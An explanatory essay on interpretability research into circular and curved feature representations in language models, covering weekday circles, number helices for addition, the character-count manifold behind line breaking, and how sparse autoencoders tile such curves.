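GPT-2 arranges the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, but it can't do arithmetic with days or months. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". It got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months, about the same as guessing. Finding a shape in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it for a given task.

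Researchers use an *intervention* to test whether a model uses a circle or curve in its activations. They change an activation while the model is running, let the later layers continue from the changed vector, and check whether the output changes as predicted. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle, and the model is asked which day is two days after Monday. If it reads the day from this circle, moving the activation from the Monday point to the Tuesday point should change its answer from Wednesday to Thursday.

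A move of 8.7 in some other direction might also disturb the output, so the experiment needs control moves of the same length that leave the circle. A random direction is the easiest control but a weak one, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions hardly affect any particular answer. A direction that the model uses for something related is a stronger control.

### Features that don't split into lines

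A circle needs two coordinates, which might be two separate features. Engels and colleagues therefore defined when a multidimensional feature is more than a combination of simpler ones. They call a feature *reducible* if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they separate into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, while dog breeds, each with its own direction, are parts that are never active together. The coordinates of a circle are not independent under any rotation, because each one limits the values the other can take.

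Real data rarely fit these definitions exactly, so the paper uses two scores. The first is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other. The second is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line, extending to each side by a tenth of the points' typical distance from that line. Two equally common features that never occur together score at least 50 per cent on the second, and points spread evenly around a circle score about 22 per cent.

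Seven equally common points at the corners of a heptagon score 29 per cent, because the band can hold two of the seven. Under a strict reading of the definition, seven exact points are reducible, since a line can pass through two of them and miss the rest. It therefore matters whether activations ever fall between the points that represent the days.

Engels and colleagues grouped the directions of an SAE for GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters and scored each one. The clusters for days, for months and for years of the twentieth century, which they had already spotted by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other interpretable examples and couldn't tell whether few exist or their method missed them.

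### Replacing the day

For the interventions, the researchers used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which can do the task. Mistral solved 31 of the 49 weekday problems and 125 of the 144 month problems, and Llama solved 29 and 143. The researchers fitted a probe that finds a circle within the first five principal components at the weekday or month token. They then replaced the prompt's point on the circle with the ideal point for another day, and set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts to remove any other information about the original day that might interfere.

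In early layers, moving the point on the circle to another day's position changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. It usually worked better than replacing all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token. Moving the point off the circle in Mistral showed that its angle largely determined the answer.

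The circle from the SAE clusters also worked, although the SAE was trained without weekday labels. After interventions with the fitted probe at layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) was on average 2.58 higher than the original answer's. With the SAE's circle, the gap was 2.01. But when the researchers applied both layer-8 circles to layer 6, the SAE's circle gave a gap of 2.32, while the fitted probe's had almost no effect.

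These results are good evidence that two dimensions carry enough information for later layers to distinguish which day the prompt mentions. They don't show that later layers add two days by moving around the circle, because any arrangement of seven distinguishable points could pass the same replacement test.

### Number helices and ordinary addition

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic add by rotating around circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized language models add ordinary numbers in a similar way. They found that the models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines steady movement along one axis with rotation around several circles of different periods.

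On a circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees, or 4, the last digit of 6 + 8 = 14. A network can add angles by multiplying coordinates, since cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm and report that interventions gave strong evidence that models use the helix for addition and subtraction. They also describe the helix as causally relevant to multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic.

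*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, rather than a clock of 12 positions. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

To locate the calculation, the researchers searched for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such subspaces at the final token held the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after the MLP, one such subspace held the answer. But at that token, the probes could not reliably find a circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25, so the layer-18 calculation probably did not use one.

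Swapping between tasks gave the clearest evidence. When the researchers moved the contents of the subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February. When they moved the contents from a question about six months after August into an addition prompt, the model produced 14. Sums of 3 and 15 were still distinct at this stage, although both stand for March. Over 60 per cent of the swaps from months to addition produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more probable. When the model had given the wrong month, the swap often still produced the correct sum, such as 30 for twenty months after October, so the mistake in those cases came from converting the sum into a month.

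Feucht and colleagues also trained probes on addition alone and found circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Changing the angles on these circles changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted. But they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural radius, which suggests that other parts of the activation also influence the answer.

They traced most of the computation in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86 per cent. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing those two shifted probability from the correct month to the months next to it.

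The earlier results on the weekday circle can still be correct, because the model has to represent which day the prompt mentions before it can look up that day's number. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition problems in one model and did not trace how the model converts the sum back into a month. But their experiments show that an intervention can establish that a model uses a shape's information and still mislead researchers about how the model computes the answer.

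### A curve that counts characters

The most detailed account of a curve in a production language model is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), first published online by Anthropic in 2025. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in documents with a fixed line width. Because the model receives tokens rather than a picture of the page, it must track the number of characters in the current line, infer the line width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

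In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line already has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting its full stop and the space before it, so the model should start a new line. To study many such cases, the researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line, the model had usually inferred the width.

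When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95 per cent of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count after the second layer (layer 1, counting from zero) with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Ten latents from a learned dictionary followed the curve. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges were wider for larger counts.

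To test whether the model uses the curve, researchers removed the six count dimensions from an early layer and compared the effect with removing six random dimensions. Removing the count dimensions greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Six random dimensions usually contain much less of an activation, so the control may have made a smaller change. The effect's restriction to line breaks is therefore more convincing than its size.

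In a second, more precise intervention on the "aluminum" prompt, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the actual count and added the average for another count. Doing this in just the six dimensions, at three early layers and the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found SAE latents in open models that are also active over a limited range of positions. It reported that skill at line breaking did not depend on model size alone, so a larger model may not represent line length better.

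### Why the curve ripples

A straight line would be a poor way to store 150 counts. If neighbouring counts were equally far apart, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. Later layers also rescale each activation before using it, which would make large counts hard to tell apart. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would avoid these problems but take 150 dimensions.

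A curve in a few dimensions can keep the vectors equally long and still separate neighbouring counts. If we place 150 counts evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are only 0.042 apart. We can add a second circle, in two more dimensions, which the counts go around five times while going around the first once. If we shrink both circles equally so that each vector still has length 1, neighbours are 0.15 apart. Counts that differ by 30 coincide on the second circle, but the first circle separates them.

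The second circle also makes the similarity between counts fall and then rise again as they get further apart. In this example, two counts have a cosine of −0.10 if they are 15 apart and 0.65 if they are 30 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the model's activations. Vectors for neighbouring counts were similar, vectors for counts further apart had negative cosines with each other, and vectors for counts further apart still had positive cosines again.

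A wavy plot alone would not establish that the curve is rippled, because PCA also produces waves from a straight progression. Such a progression with many stages would have about 91 per cent of its variance in six components, close to the 95 per cent measured here. But the inner product between two of its stages, after subtracting the average, only falls as they move apart, so the return to positive cosines is better evidence of a rippled curve than the plot or the share of variance.

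Fitting 150 counts into six dimensions is a kind of compression, but it differs from storing 150 unrelated features there. A line has exactly one length at any position in the text, so specifying it takes only about 7.2 bits, whereas unrelated features can occur together in many combinations. Giving similar counts similar vectors also helps, because mistaking 42 for 43 usually does little harm, while mistaking "French" for "dog" would be much worse.

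Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six nearest in sequence on either side and repels all the others, and the points settle into a rippled curve. The independent features in the toy networks that formed pentagons and other regular shapes had no such attraction between neighbours.

### How attention heads compare two counts

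The curve's shape also helps the model compute how much room is left. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from earlier positions by taking their inner products. If the model represented the current count and the line width as single numbers, their product would grow with both and would not peak when the line is nearly full.

On a circle, a head can produce such a peak by rotating one set of points. Suppose each character adds 2 degrees to the angle for both the current count and the line width. If the head rotates the count by 16 degrees, its inner product with the width is greatest when eight characters remain. The same rotation works for line widths of 50 or 150 characters.

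Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that do something similar with the more complicated curves. Before one head's transformation, the probe directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine of about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine was close to 1, and it peaked when the count was slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

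One head isn't enough to determine how many characters remain in the line, because its output can be the same at different distances from the end. For example, the first head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads respond most strongly to changes in different ranges, and the sum of the three outputs distinguishes distances across the whole range. Removing the two dimensions that hold this sum again mainly affected line breaks, and changing the value in those dimensions altered the predicted probability of a break.

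In later layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A single flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from those that don't. On real text, scores based on this boundary were higher for a randomly chosen line break than for a randomly chosen position without one 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors occur because the model can't always predict the next word.

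### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

Every count from 1 to 150 can occur in text, but the meaning of a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday is less clear. Engels and colleagues thought such a point might represent time. They found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, then treated the days as a continuous curve. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, drew a smooth curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it. As they moved from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved along a straight line between the same endpoints, probability jumped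 between days that aren't neighbours.

They also measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it gives without intervention. The average distance was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight line, where 0 means a perfect match. Months, letters and ages gave similar ratios. When they instead searched for activations that produce a natural sequence of outputs, the resulting path had an R² of 0.77 with the weekday curve, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

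The comparison is strong evidence for going through the intermediate days, but weaker evidence about the parts of the curve between them. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so we would expect the model to give those answers there. A more demanding control would join each day to the next with a straight segment. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the order of the days, not the curve's smoothness.

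Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the space between the days more directly. They moved activations at constant speed around a fitted circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, early enough for many later layers to process the change. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The same stepwise pattern appeared with the prompts from the earlier study. At layer 28 the response was smoother, probably because little computation remains before the output.

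They then measured how strongly small changes at layer 2 affect layer 28. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these areas of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle like the spokes of a wheel. The pattern was the same in Mistral-7B, but in GPT-2 XL it was clear mainly for movements around the circle.

The researchers tested whether the space between days represents time. They gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, and an equally long move in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03. As a control, they made equally long moves in the direction that separates "late" from "early", after removing its component along the circle. These moves changed the prediction by 1.1 hours towards late and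 1.8 hours towards early.

The shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen appeared again, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Weather phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. The model does represent time of day, but mainly in a direction almost perpendicular to the plane of the days.

Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce points between days on the circle either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", less certainty generally moved the activation along a single day's radius towards the centre of the circle. Web text gave a similar result. The points for each day were widely scattered, but much of the scatter arose because the surrounding text shifted all seven days together. Removing this common shift reduced the typical spread from 0.65 to 0.23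 of the circle's radius and left seven separate clusters.

These experiments are better evidence for seven states arranged in a circle than for a continuous scale of days. The sensitivity results are the weaker evidence, because part of the pattern came from the output scores for weekday names and researchers don't yet know how reliably low sensitivity identifies activations that occur naturally. Days are an unusually discrete concept, so the results might differ for colours or temperatures.

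The result bears on whether the days are in superposition. The sine and cosine of an angle don't overlap, but seven separate states in the same plane can count as seven features with overlapping directions. The days' order may come from which days occur together in text, as it did for the months in Prieto and colleagues' small networks.

### One curve or many directions?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as complementary descriptions of the same representation of line length. They discovered the mechanism through the latents, without knowing beforehand what shape to look for, but the attention heads were easier to understand as rotations of a curve. Breaking a curve into many latents, they write, imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation. But to describe the curve directly, researchers must know which quantity it represents, which is much harder for a concept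 they can't easily measure.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) take a stronger position in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, arguing that curves and surfaces, not individual directions, should be the basic units of interpretation. They build on work such as *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025), which connects the geometry of activations to the structure of the concept they represent. On this view, the distance between a model's representations of two colours or dates can be meaningful, as well as the direction of each one.

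An SAE could represent a curve compactly, using the same few latents for every point, or it could *tile* the curve, using different latents for different stretches. An ordinary SAE tends to tile because of the penalty on activity. Suppose a point lies on a circle of radius 1, midway between the directions of two latents. If the latents are 90 degrees apart, their values must add up to 1.41 to reconstruct the point. If they are 30 degrees apart, a total of 1.04 is enough. Adding latents therefore lowers the penalty, even though the circle still has only two dimensions.

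Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and none represented the curves compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well past the number that its dimensions would require. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Most of the dictionaries were between the two extremes, with many latents covering overlapping parts of a curve, which the researchers call *dilution*.

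This tiling could explain several known problems with SAEs. Two training runs can tile the same curve differently and both reconstruct it well, so their latents need not match. Increasing a single latent can push an activation off the curve, which may make steering unreliable. The description of one latent may also be misleading without the others on the same curve. The experiments make these explanations plausible, but SAEs also fail to recover known features from artificial data with no curves, so tiling can't be the only cause.

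It is also hard to tell which latents belong to the same curve. Engels and colleagues had grouped latents that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted a model of which latents tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after accounting for the other latents. This separated latents for colours, days and temperatures where grouping by direction did not, although the comparison used only three latents for each concept. The method also found a new group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider such grouping an unreliable workaround until methods exist that look for shapes directly.

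The weekday results are a reason not to treat every fitted curve as a basic unit. An SAE with one latent for each day might describe seven discrete states better than a smooth curve does. The case for a curve is stronger for line length, because intermediate values are common and replacing one count with another changes the model's decisions.

Curved features can be in superposition too. Engels and colleagues proposed a version of the superposition hypothesis in which activations are sums of many sparse features, each with a few dimensions, in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A layer of width 4,096 has room for 682 six-dimensional subspaces at right angles to one another, so if a model had more than 682 curves like the one for line length, some would have to overlap. If an SAE used ten latents for each of 500 such curves, its 5,000 latents would outnumber the layer's dimensions even though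 the curves could all be perpendicular.
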